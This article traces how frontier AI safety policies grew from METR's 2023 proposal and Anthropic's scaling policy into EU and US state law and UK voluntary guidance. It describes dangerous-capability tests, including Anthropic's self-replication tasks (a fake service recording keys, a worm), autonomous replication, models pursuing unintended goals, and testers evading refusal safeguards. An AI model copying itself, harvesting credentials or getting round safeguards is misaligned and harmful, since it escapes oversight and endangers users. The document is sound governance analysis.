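# How company frontier AI safety policies became a basis for law in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom

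## What a frontier AI safety policy is and how law can build on one

A frontier AI safety policy is a document in which a company that develops advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies give these policies various names, including "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". They wrote them voluntarily at first, but by the end of 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had made some version of them a legal requirement, while the US federal government and the United Kingdom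 still relied on voluntary arrangements.

### What the document contains

A frontier AI safety policy applies to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Because that boundary moves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no numerical limit. A law usually needs a firmer definition so that companies can know in advance whether a duty applies to them. Regulators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

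As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP presents systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set reporting duties at 10²⁶. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need a little over 300 years to perform 10²⁵ of them. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need just under twelve days, or nearly four months for 10²⁶. Compute is a crude proxy for risk, since it measures how much computation went into training a model and reveals little about what the model can do with a pathogen. But a compute threshold is easier to administer because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, only a few companies can carry out training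 runs of this size, and only once or twice a year, so the rule doesn't affect the rest of the industry.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) discusses the case of chemical and biological weapons. The ideal experiment would give determined people without relevant expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. This would be too dangerous to run, but developers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless pathogen and pose similar difficulties. Such tasks take time and money, and most tests in use in 2024 were far simpler, such as sets of questions on chemistry and biology. Question sets are informative mainly when a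 model does badly, because a model that cannot answer them is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, while a good score does not establish whether it could. Testers may also underrate a model by prompting it poorly or withholding tools that later users will have, or overrate it because it memorised similar tasks in training.

A capability threshold is the stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined, one threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One main group of safeguards stops users from getting dangerous help from the model, for instance by training it to refuse or by monitoring requests. The other stops outsiders from stealing the model's weights,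 the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes it refuse.

Together these parts form a conditional promise, or if-then commitment. If a test shows that a model has ability X, the developer puts safeguard Y in place before continuing, and delays release or further training for as long as that takes. A careful developer leaves a margin by acting when tests suggest that the threshold is near. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, part of the appeal is that people who disagree about whether a dangerous ability is imminent can still agree on what should follow if it arrives. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that the safeguard needs a measurable standard of its own. Promising "strong filters" commits a developer to very little, so it could instead promise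 that hired attackers will fail to get past the filters in 200 hours of trying, a claim that a test can refute.

### Four legal duties and one imaginary policy

A legislature can do four things with such a document. It can require the developer to publish it (a publication duty), list the matters that it has to cover (a content duty), penalise the developer for breaking it (a compliance duty), and have someone else review the document, the developer's compliance or the model itself (an outside check). To see what each one adds, take an imaginary developer, Larkfield, with a one-page policy on biological risk:

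1. Before releasing a model, Larkfield will test whether it helps people with a basic education in biology to complete harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a biological weapon.
2. If the model gives them significant help, Larkfield will block requests for such help and protect the model's weights against theft by criminal groups.
3. Larkfield will not release the model until both safeguards work.
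4. Larkfield's chief executive decides whether the help is significant, and may amend this policy.

Without any law, Larkfield can keep this page private and disregard it. If a law requires Larkfield to publish it, customers, journalists, rivals and the company's own staff can compare it with what other developers promise and complain if Larkfield departs from it. Embarrassment is the only sanction, however, and Larkfield can limit it by choosing what to disclose. It can cut the page to a paragraph about its commitment to safety before publishing, or publish the whole page but withhold every test result.

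The paragraph on devotion would not satisfy a content duty. Suppose the statute requires each developer to describe its tests, define its thresholds, name its safeguards and explain who makes decisions. Larkfield's page already touches on all of these, and "significant help" is a definition of a sort, so the company would not have to change anything. The legislature can go further and require measurable thresholds, as the EU's Code of Practice does in a passage that METR reproduces. Larkfield would then have to write something like "at least twice as many participants finish the tasks with the model as without it". But the company would still choose the figure, so it could write "five times as many" instead.

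Under a compliance duty, Larkfield faces a fine if it releases a model that has crossed the threshold before the safeguards work. California's SB 53 combines this duty with publication, requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Larkfield can still avoid triggering the safeguards. The chief executive can conclude that the help was not significant. The staff who run the test can give participants one afternoon with the model instead of two weeks. Unless the statute restricts amendments, the company can rewrite its policy just before the release. At the next revision, its lawyers will point out that the company could violate any precise promise, but would find it hard to break one hedged with "may consider" or "as appropriate", phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in most company frameworks. A compliance duty on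 its own can therefore make the policy weaker.

How far an outside check closes these gaps depends on what the outsider examines. A regulator who reviews the policy can send it back because "five times as many" is too lax. An auditor who reads the test records can discover that the testing took a single afternoon. An independent evaluator with access to the model can repeat the experiment and may get a different result. These checks can still favor Larkfield if the regulator has no biologists on its staff, the auditor hopes to keep Larkfield as a client, or the evaluator has only three days. If the law provides only for an audit of compliance, the auditor may correctly certify that Larkfield followed its policy even though the policy offers little protection.

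### Rules about planning

Regulators faced these difficulties in other industries long before AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Technology-based rules prescribe conduct, such as using particular equipment. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a maximum level of emissions, and leave the method to the firm. Management-based rules apply to planning. The firm must study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them that meets general criteria. In some versions, it must also follow the plan and keep records showing that it has done so.

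In their account, the choice depends on two conditions. Where a regulator can easily measure the harm that firms do, a performance rule usually works. Where firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, the regulator can identify a good method once and require every firm to use it. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where neither condition holds and the firm knows much more than the regulator about what could go wrong.

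Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. The harm that matters most is a rare catastrophe, and a regulator can't wait for one to happen in order to measure it. Only a few companies build frontier models, so they vary less than food factories do, but Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time as variety, and frontier models change very fast. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) make a similar argument about AI in general. They write that a guardrail requires the regulator to know the course of the road, and that AI has too many uses and develops too quickly for that. They accept prescriptive rules in narrow cases where the right response is clear, such as requiring a chatbot to offer crisis line details to a user who asks how to harm themselves.

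Food-safety plans are an older example. US meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under it, a plant lists the hazards at each stage of production, identifies the points where it can remove or reduce them, and sets a limit for each point. A plant that cooks chicken, for example, might set a minimum temperature for the oven. The plan also covers how often staff check that each limit is met and what they do when a batch fails. An AI developer's threshold is similar to the temperature limit, and its promise to withhold a model is similar to a rule against shipping a failed batch.

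HACCP combines a content duty, a compliance duty and inspection, although US plants do not need their plans approved beforehand. Massachusetts regulates toxic chemicals differently. Firms that use large quantities must write a plan for reducing them and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but the plan stays confidential and the firm need not carry it out. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects their planning had identified. Coglianese and Lazer see this as a case where no compliance duty is necessary because planning uncovers measures that are in the firm's own interest. They think such cases are less common than those in which the firm has too little reason either to plan or to act.

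The record of HACCP is mixed. *Salmonella* became roughly 10 to 60 per cent less common in meat, depending on the product, after the rules took effect, and illness from seven bacteria that US authorities track fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who report these figures, warn that the figures do not control for other causes. But when the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plan, not whether the plan was adequate.

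Two decades earlier, *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite 1982) had proposed a stricter arrangement in which each company would write rules for its own circumstances. An agency would approve the rules or send them back for revision, and citizens' groups could comment. Once the rules were approved, breaking them would be an offence. A compliance group inside the company would handle routine enforcement, and its director would commit a crime by failing to tell the agency when management overruled the group. Braithwaite's scheme depends on government approval of the rules and punishment for breaking them, whereas legislatures can choose whether to include either in management-based regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite later expanded the article into a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation*.

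### The objection that firms will write weak rules

Braithwaite himself raised the objection that company lawyers would go over their rules more closely than any official, and would slip in provisions whose effect the agency missed. Coglianese and Lazer use a numerical example to show how a firm could also be discouraged from looking for hazards. The firm sees a 10 per cent chance that a study of its operations will reveal a way to gain $1 million. The study's expected value is $100,000, so the firm will go ahead if the study costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study will reveal a hazard which the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million, the expected value becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or minus $100,000, and the firm prefers not to do the study. If it does the study anyway, it has reason to leave out of its plan any hazard that an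 inspector is unlikely to spot. They conclude that a duty to carry out plans needs to be accompanied by some duty to plan, if only to make the planning transparent. An AI law that only punished developers for breaking their own policies would favour those who tested least.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the objection to the companies' voluntary policies, under which each company defines safety, tests itself against its own definition and interprets the results. Schuett, as summarised in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), argues that the high cost of pausing development tempts developers to comply only superficially, and recommends internal audit as a remedy. Anterola, Ball and colleagues write in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that competition makes the problem worse, because once one company adopts a weaker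 trigger for its safeguards, the others come under pressure to match it.

The usual response is to set minimum standards for the companies' rules. Braithwaite would have agencies reject any rule that fell below standards set by the legislature, and thought that some limits, such as the amount of dust in a coal mine, should be national and non-negotiable. The US Department of Agriculture set minimum standards of this kind when it added tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its requirement for food-safety plans. Public scrutiny can also help. Mine safety officials told Braithwaite that in some cases protests by local miners had made their agency reverse its approval of a company's plan for supporting the mine roof.

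Defenders also argue that the alternative, rules written by governments, is subject to business influence too. Braithwaite quotes a former head of the US drug manufacturers' association, who said that the association had commented on 60 proposed regulations and that every one had included a significant part of its suggestions. Braithwaite suspected that a company would find its own simple rules no easier to evade than a government's complicated ones, but acknowledged that only evidence could settle this.

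A minimum standard is hard to set for AI. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common minimum thresholds from expected harm. They multiplied the number of attempted attacks in a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm a successful attack does, then subtracted the same product for a world without the AI model. They could estimate these terms for cyberattacks, though they assumed many of the values. They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons, the subject of Larkfield's page. A legislature choosing between "twice as many" and "five times as many" would lack the same evidence, but it could still require Larkfield to explain its choice to someone able to dispute it.

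## The first responsible scaling policies and the dispute over them, 2023

The first frontier AI safety policies grew out of research on how to test models. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) argued that developers should use dangerous-capability evaluations to decide whether to train and release a model. The paper, written by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit organisations, considered harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption such as a war between states. It proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued goals its developer had not intended.

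Under the plan proposed by Shevlane and colleagues, a developer would test weaker models before a large training run and try to forecast how the new one would perform. If a result was worrying, the developer could delay the run, change its methods or train a smaller model. Outside researchers and auditors would also run tests, and eventually a regulator or auditor might have to approve risky training runs. They did not specify which result should lead to which response.

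Experts close to the companies already agreed on the need for testing. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society. Ninety-eight per cent agreed at least somewhat that leading developers should evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit them. The survey team chose whom to invite, so the result is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments should set safety standards for frontier models, enforce compliance, possibly through licences, and require developers to register and report.

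On 21 July 2023, before the first responsible scaling policies were published, the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had voluntarily agreed to test their models before release and to protect unreleased weights. The companies did not say what test result would make them hold a model back.

### METR's proposal

METR, then called ARC Evals and still part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposed that developers settle this in advance. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, a good policy has five components:

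- **Limits:** the observations about a model's abilities that would make further scaling unsafe. "Scaling" covers any increase in a system's abilities, including gains from better tools or training methods.
- **Protections:** the safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain the risk.
- **Evaluation:** the procedures for catching early signs that a model is approaching a limit.
- **Response:** the developer's readiness to pause if a model passes a limit and the protections cannot catch up quickly.
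- **Accountability:** the means by which outsiders can check that the developer keeps its promises, criticise the policy and see how it changes.

METR's main example was a language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer would need to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get this help, and that nobody could steal the weights. If it could not prevent misuse, it could not use the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as it could and stop developing models with such abilities until its security improved. A developer that prevented both could keep offering the model, which would probably also be useful for medical research.

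The other example was "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of an AI system to acquire resources, copy itself to new computers and cope with obstacles. A criminal group could use such a system as an unusually flexible computer worm. METR thought that a developer whose model had this ability might have to confine it to extremely secure settings or pause further development if security was inadequate. For abilities that could cause human extinction, METR suggested that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause, because adequate protections could require scientific advances with no predictable timeline.

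Because a pause by one company does not stop its rivals, METR offered developers an optional clause that would let a company continue scaling if it judged the risk from other developers unacceptably high and had tried every other way of reducing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. These conditions are demanding as written, but the company itself decides whether it has met them. It would also be most tempted to use the clause when competition was fiercest, because a pause would hurt it most then.

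### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, and credited METR with substantial help. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The definition excludes harm that AI causes indirectly through wider changes in society. US state laws later defined catastrophic risk similarly, by the number of deaths or injuries or the amount of money lost.

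The policy sorts models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens.

| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly poses no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program | Nothing further |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful in practice. Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model here | Basic security, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and tests for ASL-3 warning signs |
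| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of replicating itself | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat, and no release until expert testers fail to get dangerous help |
| ASL-4 | Undefined in 2023 | A definition, with tests, before training ASL-3 models |

For self-replication, Anthropic gave five sample tasks that would take an expert roughly two to eight hours each. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service that secretly recorded customers' access keys, and in another, write a worm that would spread to poorly protected machines on a test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, since Anthropic assumed that a developer could easily improve on a 10 per cent success rate. Passing half the tasks triggered the ASL-3 warning.

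Anthropic set the warning below the level at which a model would become dangerous, because a model can improve between tests. It measured progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. It would test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to set the warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level. If the warning is at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6, a model that passes at just under 1 unit is tested again at just under 4, a third short of the danger. The remaining margin allows for the time the tests take. The factor of six was a guess, since nobody had built an ASL-3 model to check it against.

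Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if a test triggered a warning before the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. If it found the model close to ASL-3, training would not resume until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would tightly restrict access to the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But the company could conclude that a test had been too cautious, replace it and continue training, as long as it updated the policy first. Its board approved such updates after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic created to help govern the company.

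Anthropic's exception for rivals' conduct was narrower than METR's. Anthropic envisaged loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, it would consult governments and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

Anthropic wrote that it did not yet know the right safeguards for models beyond ASL-3, and it compared its approach to "building the airplane while flying it". A participant in the online debate *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called the result "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions". That is fair for ASL-4, where Anthropic had promised only to make commitments later, but on ASL-3 the policy was far more specific than anything the companies had agreed with the White House.

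### Would voluntary policies be practice for regulation?

METR hoped that governments would eventually require dangerous-capability evaluations and restrict models that failed them. It presented voluntary policies as practice for such rules. The argument depends on five premises, of which METR stated the first four:

1. Rules based on these evaluations will take a lot of trial and error to get right.
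2. Companies can start on this sooner than governments can.
3. Outsiders will compare and criticise the companies' policies, and the policies will improve.
4. Regulators can then borrow the methods and hire the people who developed them, while asking for more than the companies asked of themselves.
5. Voluntary policies will not weaken the pressure for regulation in the meantime.

The need for trial and error is hard to dispute. Anthropic expected its five sample tasks to change substantially, and acknowledged disagreement about which threats mattered and how to measure them. But trial and error may not be enough. METR warned that nobody could be sure of finding tests that caught real dangers without constant false alarms, and in 2026 Anterola and colleagues still found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons.

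Companies started quickly. METR had hoped that more than one developer would have a "reasonably strong" policy within a few months, and OpenAI published a policy in December 2023. But when METR reviewed the twelve existing policies in December 2025, it found that only nine included capability thresholds, eight included conditions for halting development, and seven included plans to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Developers had also gained experience of testing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials that compared novices with and without the model's help, and tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Experience of withholding a finished product while competitors sell theirs is harder to get, because a company gains it only when a test goes badly and its safeguards are not ready.

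Anthropic's policy also drew outside criticism. *Responsible Scaling*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, compared the policy with UK government guidance, and its main recommendations included risk thresholds that outsiders could verify. The later Anthropic threshold that METR quotes is more precise than version 1.0 because it specifies whom the model would help and what it would help them do. But vague hedges were still common in 2025, as Stelling and colleagues found, and critics had no means of making companies replace them.

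Legislators and regulators took over much of the design of these policies, as METR had predicted. They required more than the companies had offered in some cases but not in others. The EU Code of Practice requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, whereas Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework as flexible. California's SB 53 stays close to existing company practice because it requires large developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose what those thresholds are.

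The fifth premise, that voluntary policies would not get in the way of regulation, was the one that people fought over in October 2023.

### The October 2023 dispute

The British government was about to host an international summit on AI safety, and "responsible capability scaling" was on the agenda. Critics feared that governments would endorse the companies' policies in place of binding limits. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, said in *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023) that heads of government seemed ready to agree to a style of regulation that would let companies continue almost unchecked.

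ControlAI, a campaign group formed that month, made the case in more detail in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023). Miotti objected that the policies reversed the burden of proof. He argued that companies in other dangerous industries have to show that an activity is safe, whereas under these policies development would continue until a test showed that the model was dangerous. He added that nobody could enforce the policies, that safeguards for the most advanced systems did not exist, that companies did not have to say how they would respond to a dangerous result, and that no set of tests could cover every danger. He wanted governments to cap training compute worldwide at 10²⁴ FLOP and confine any work above the cap to a single international institution.

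Some of these objections fit Anthropic's policy better than others. The company conceded that it lacked safeguards for ASL-4 and that its tests were incomplete, and no outside body could penalise it for breaking its commitments. The objection about missing responses does not apply, because Anthropic had set out what it would do in each case, from pausing training to restricting access to the model's weights. The objection about the burden of proof is partly right, because Anthropic presumed that a model below the warning level was acceptable. Above that level, it would release a model only after expert testers had tried and failed to extract dangerous help, which put much of the burden back on the company.

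Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, criticised the policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, posted on 25 October 2023. He argued that organisations in other hazardous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable, in both probability and severity, and then show that they stay below that level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designs with an expected frequency of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive in the world by itself. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that if a model did survive, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had bad luck.

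Campos proposed that independent experts estimate the annual chance that someone would steal an ASL-3 model, and then the chance that a theft would lead to an attack. If, to use invented figures, they put the first at 10 per cent and the second at 1 per cent, the annual risk by that route would be 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, and the public could debate whether to accept it. Such figures would rest largely on judgement, but Campos replied that nuclear engineers had also lacked data on accidents in the 1970s and had become more careful by making estimates. His own evidence was thin. He reported annual extinction risks from ASL-3 systems of between 1 and 5 per cent, based on asking forecasters and safety researchers around him.

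Campos called METR's clause on rivals the "white knight clause" because every company regards itself as the responsible one and so could always find grounds to use it. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version. On regulation, he expected companies to lobby for undemanding policies, and policymakers to accept these because they could not tell them from demanding ones.

Defenders of the policies agreed with some of this criticism. Paul Christiano, who had developed much of the idea with METR, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies could not replace regulation, since some companies would not adopt them and nobody would adequately oversee those that did. He thought a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, but conceded that people could reasonably refuse to call a company "responsible" if it still imposed a 1 per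 cent risk of extinction. He also wanted independent oversight of changes to Anthropic's policy. He thought a lasting global pause that included the production of computing hardware would reduce risk further. But a pause on large training runs in the West alone, he argued, might drive development to countries with laxer rules and allow a faster catch-up later, once more hardware had accumulated.

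Christiano, who acknowledged that he was not an expert on policy, expected voluntary policies to make regulation easier by giving governments information about existing practice and by making strict precautions seem legitimate. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its policy, had gone further on 14 October in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could campaign to have that condition written into the policies. Once most companies had committed to such policies, he thought, governments would have an obvious reason to require the rest to do the same. This works if a government sets the condition, but a company that decides for itself when to resume faces the same competition that made it hurry.

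Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *We're Not Ready* (27 October 2023) for a conditional pause because he thought a coalition was needed. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at more than 10 per cent if companies developed it soon on the current path, and said there would be a global pause if everyone shared his views. Since they did not, he preferred a policy that people who doubted the danger could also support. Campos replied that a conditional pause was a compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky, as the reaction of more pessimistic people had shown.

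Leahy and a co-author who gave only his first name, Gabe, accused safety advocates of lying by publicly promoting scaling policies while privately wanting all progress towards human-level AI to stop. One reader replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. Christiano and Karnofsky said publicly that month that they would prefer a pause under the right conditions, so they were not concealing that preference.

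Karnofsky argued more carefully than Christiano about displacement. He admitted that governments might refrain from regulating, or simply write the companies' policies into law. But he expected politicians to treat the companies' standards as a minimum if the public strongly favoured tougher rules, and he thought a standard that included conditional pauses would be better than nothing if it did not. This overlooks the possibility, central to Campos's case, that the policies reduce public demand for tougher rules by reassuring people. A reader who replied to Campos identified another disagreement, over how much time governments will have. A weak first law can lead to a better one if governments have many chances to revise AI rules, but it may be the only law that matters if dangerous systems arrive within a few years.

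The EU and three US states later made versions of these voluntary policies compulsory, which is evidence against the fear that the policies would prevent regulation altogether. Regulation might still have been stricter without them. California lets companies choose their own thresholds, which is close to what Karnofsky had listed as a risk.

### What METR changed on 26 October

METR revised its post a month after publishing it and a day after Campos's essay appeared. METR said it was responding to readers who worried that the post would seem to present the policies as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause.

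The original introduction called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe and described policies that would not be "unduly burdensome" or prevent safe development. In the revised introduction, METR claimed only that widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce risk compared with "business as usual". It added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It had designed the policies as a first step for companies rather than for policymakers, it said, and did not intend them to replace regulation "now or in the future".

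METR's smaller changes weakened its claims further. It had described the policies as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, and Leahy and Gabe had objected that this made a moratorium look extreme. METR changed the heading to "Broad appeal". In September it had written that adopting a policy should signal that a developer "will in fact" recognise when scaling becomes too dangerous. In October it wrote that adoption should "ideally" signal how likely the developer was to do so.

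In the edit, METR kept the September passage that named regulation as a longer-term aim and described voluntary policies as a testbed for it. It also kept the clause on rivals. Campos had asked for a prominent warning that the policies were not a recommendation to governments, and the new introduction came close to giving one. He had also asked METR to point to the measures it would consider sufficient, but the revised post did not list any.

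Control AI says its campaign kept an endorsement of scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué, but the group's own account is weak evidence that the campaign had this effect.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled "beta", on 18 December 2023. Whereas Anthropic gave each model a single safety level, OpenAI graded models separately for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for persuasion and for autonomy, on a scale from low to critical. It graded each model before and after applying safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if every grade was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if every grade was high or lower. A model with dangerous knowledge of biology could therefore be released if refusal training and monitoring lowered its grade enough,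 so the release decision depended heavily on how hard testers tried to get around those safeguards.

Under the beta, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence and make recommendations, the company's leadership would decide, and the board could overrule the leadership. The second version kept the beta's separate treatment of release and development. As METR quotes it, a high capability requires safeguards before release, and a critical one also requires them during development.

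Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed on 17 May 2024. The company's researchers identified the routes by which a model could cause severe harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need for each, which they called "critical capability levels". The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It also used separate scales for protection against theft and restrictions on use, which Anthropic had combined into one level. For example, a model that could speed up AI research might need very strong protection against theft but few limits on what ordinary users could ask of it.

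OpenAI planned to test its models at least every time effective compute doubled, Anthropic every time it increased fourfold and Google DeepMind every time it increased sixfold. Google DeepMind also committed to less in other respects. It did not specify which protections each capability level would require, and it aimed to have its framework in operation only by early 2025. If a model reached a warning level before the protections were ready, the company would either pause further deployment or development, or adopt additional measures such as more precise tests. Anthropic had promised to stop training while it investigated, so outsiders could more easily have detected a breach of its commitment.

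## The UK summits and the Seoul commitments, 2023 to 2024

The British government took up the idea within weeks of Anthropic's first policy. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit, which Britain was to host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, the same day the government published its own guide to what such policies could contain. Inflection AI published its policies soon after.

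Both the request and the guide began with "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for the core of a frontier AI safety policy. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described this as a developer stating in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause.

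### The government's list

The UK Government's guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), sets out 42 practices under nine headings. Six headings correspond to promises that companies had made to the White House in July, such as testing models and protecting their weights. The government added headings on misuse and training data, and listed responsible capability scaling first, though it said the order did not reflect importance. The seven practices under that heading cover most of what METR had proposed a month earlier.

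| METR's component | The government's version | What the government added |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Risk thresholds set in advance, with tests on which different observers would agree | Thresholds based on unacceptable outcomes, such as a significant rise in cyberattacks or fraud |
| Protections | Specific safeguards for each threshold | A fresh assessment of the remaining risk, and small or reversible releases before large ones |
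| Evaluation | Risk assessment before development and before release, then monitoring | Expert forecasts and unexpected findings as evidence alongside planned tests |
| Response | Preparations to pause training or reduce access | Advance warning to customers that they may lose access |
| Accountability | Board approval, named decision-makers and outside verification | Notice to governments when a model reaches a threshold, and again before release |

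The biggest addition was that the government wanted developers to report every threshold a model reached. METR had asked them to tell state authorities if they invoked the clause on rivals. The government also came closer to what Campos was demanding that same week by suggesting that companies adopt criteria for acceptable risk, such as reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", but it let them express the criteria in words instead of numbers.

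The government was also more specific than METR about outside testing. It suggested giving independent evaluators enough time, the ability to train the model further, and a version without its safeguards, so they could judge what a thief or a determined user might get the model to do.

The government's list omitted parts of METR's proposal. METR had wanted outsiders to be able to see that a developer was not changing its policy in a rushed or opaque way. The government encouraged companies to keep refining their thresholds but suggested no procedure for amendments. It also left out METR's suggestion of an indefinite pause for abilities that could cause human extinction. It dropped the clause on rivals too, which makes its list stricter than METR's proposal on that point.

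More importantly, the government's version had less force. METR had described what a good policy needs to include, but the government called its list a "potential menu", said companies were best placed to judge which items applied to them, and stressed that the list was not government policy. Larkfield could have answered the request with its one-page policy or a paragraph about its commitment to safety, and ministers could not have rejected either.

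### How the companies answered

Anthropic was the only company that already had a scaling policy. In its answer, it restated its promise to pause scaling or delay a release whenever its safety procedures fell behind, and said it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. OpenAI was still writing its Risk-Informed Development Policy, and Microsoft referred the government to that unfinished document. Google DeepMind said it was preparing its risk management for future models.

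Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published a rapid review through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Fifteen researchers scored the six policies on each of the 42 practices, giving two points if a company met the practice, one if it "maybe" did and none if it did not. Anthropic scored 82 per cent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75 each, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48. No company had invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none had met the practice on preparing for worst-case misuse.

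The scores are a weaker measure of scaling policies than they appear, because the reviewers gave all 42 practices equal weight even though they called the publication of scaling policies a particular priority. The seven practices on scaling were worth 14 of the 84 available points, so a company with no scaling policy could have scored 83 per cent, more than Anthropic, by meeting every other practice. A company judged to have "maybe" met every practice would have scored 50 per cent.

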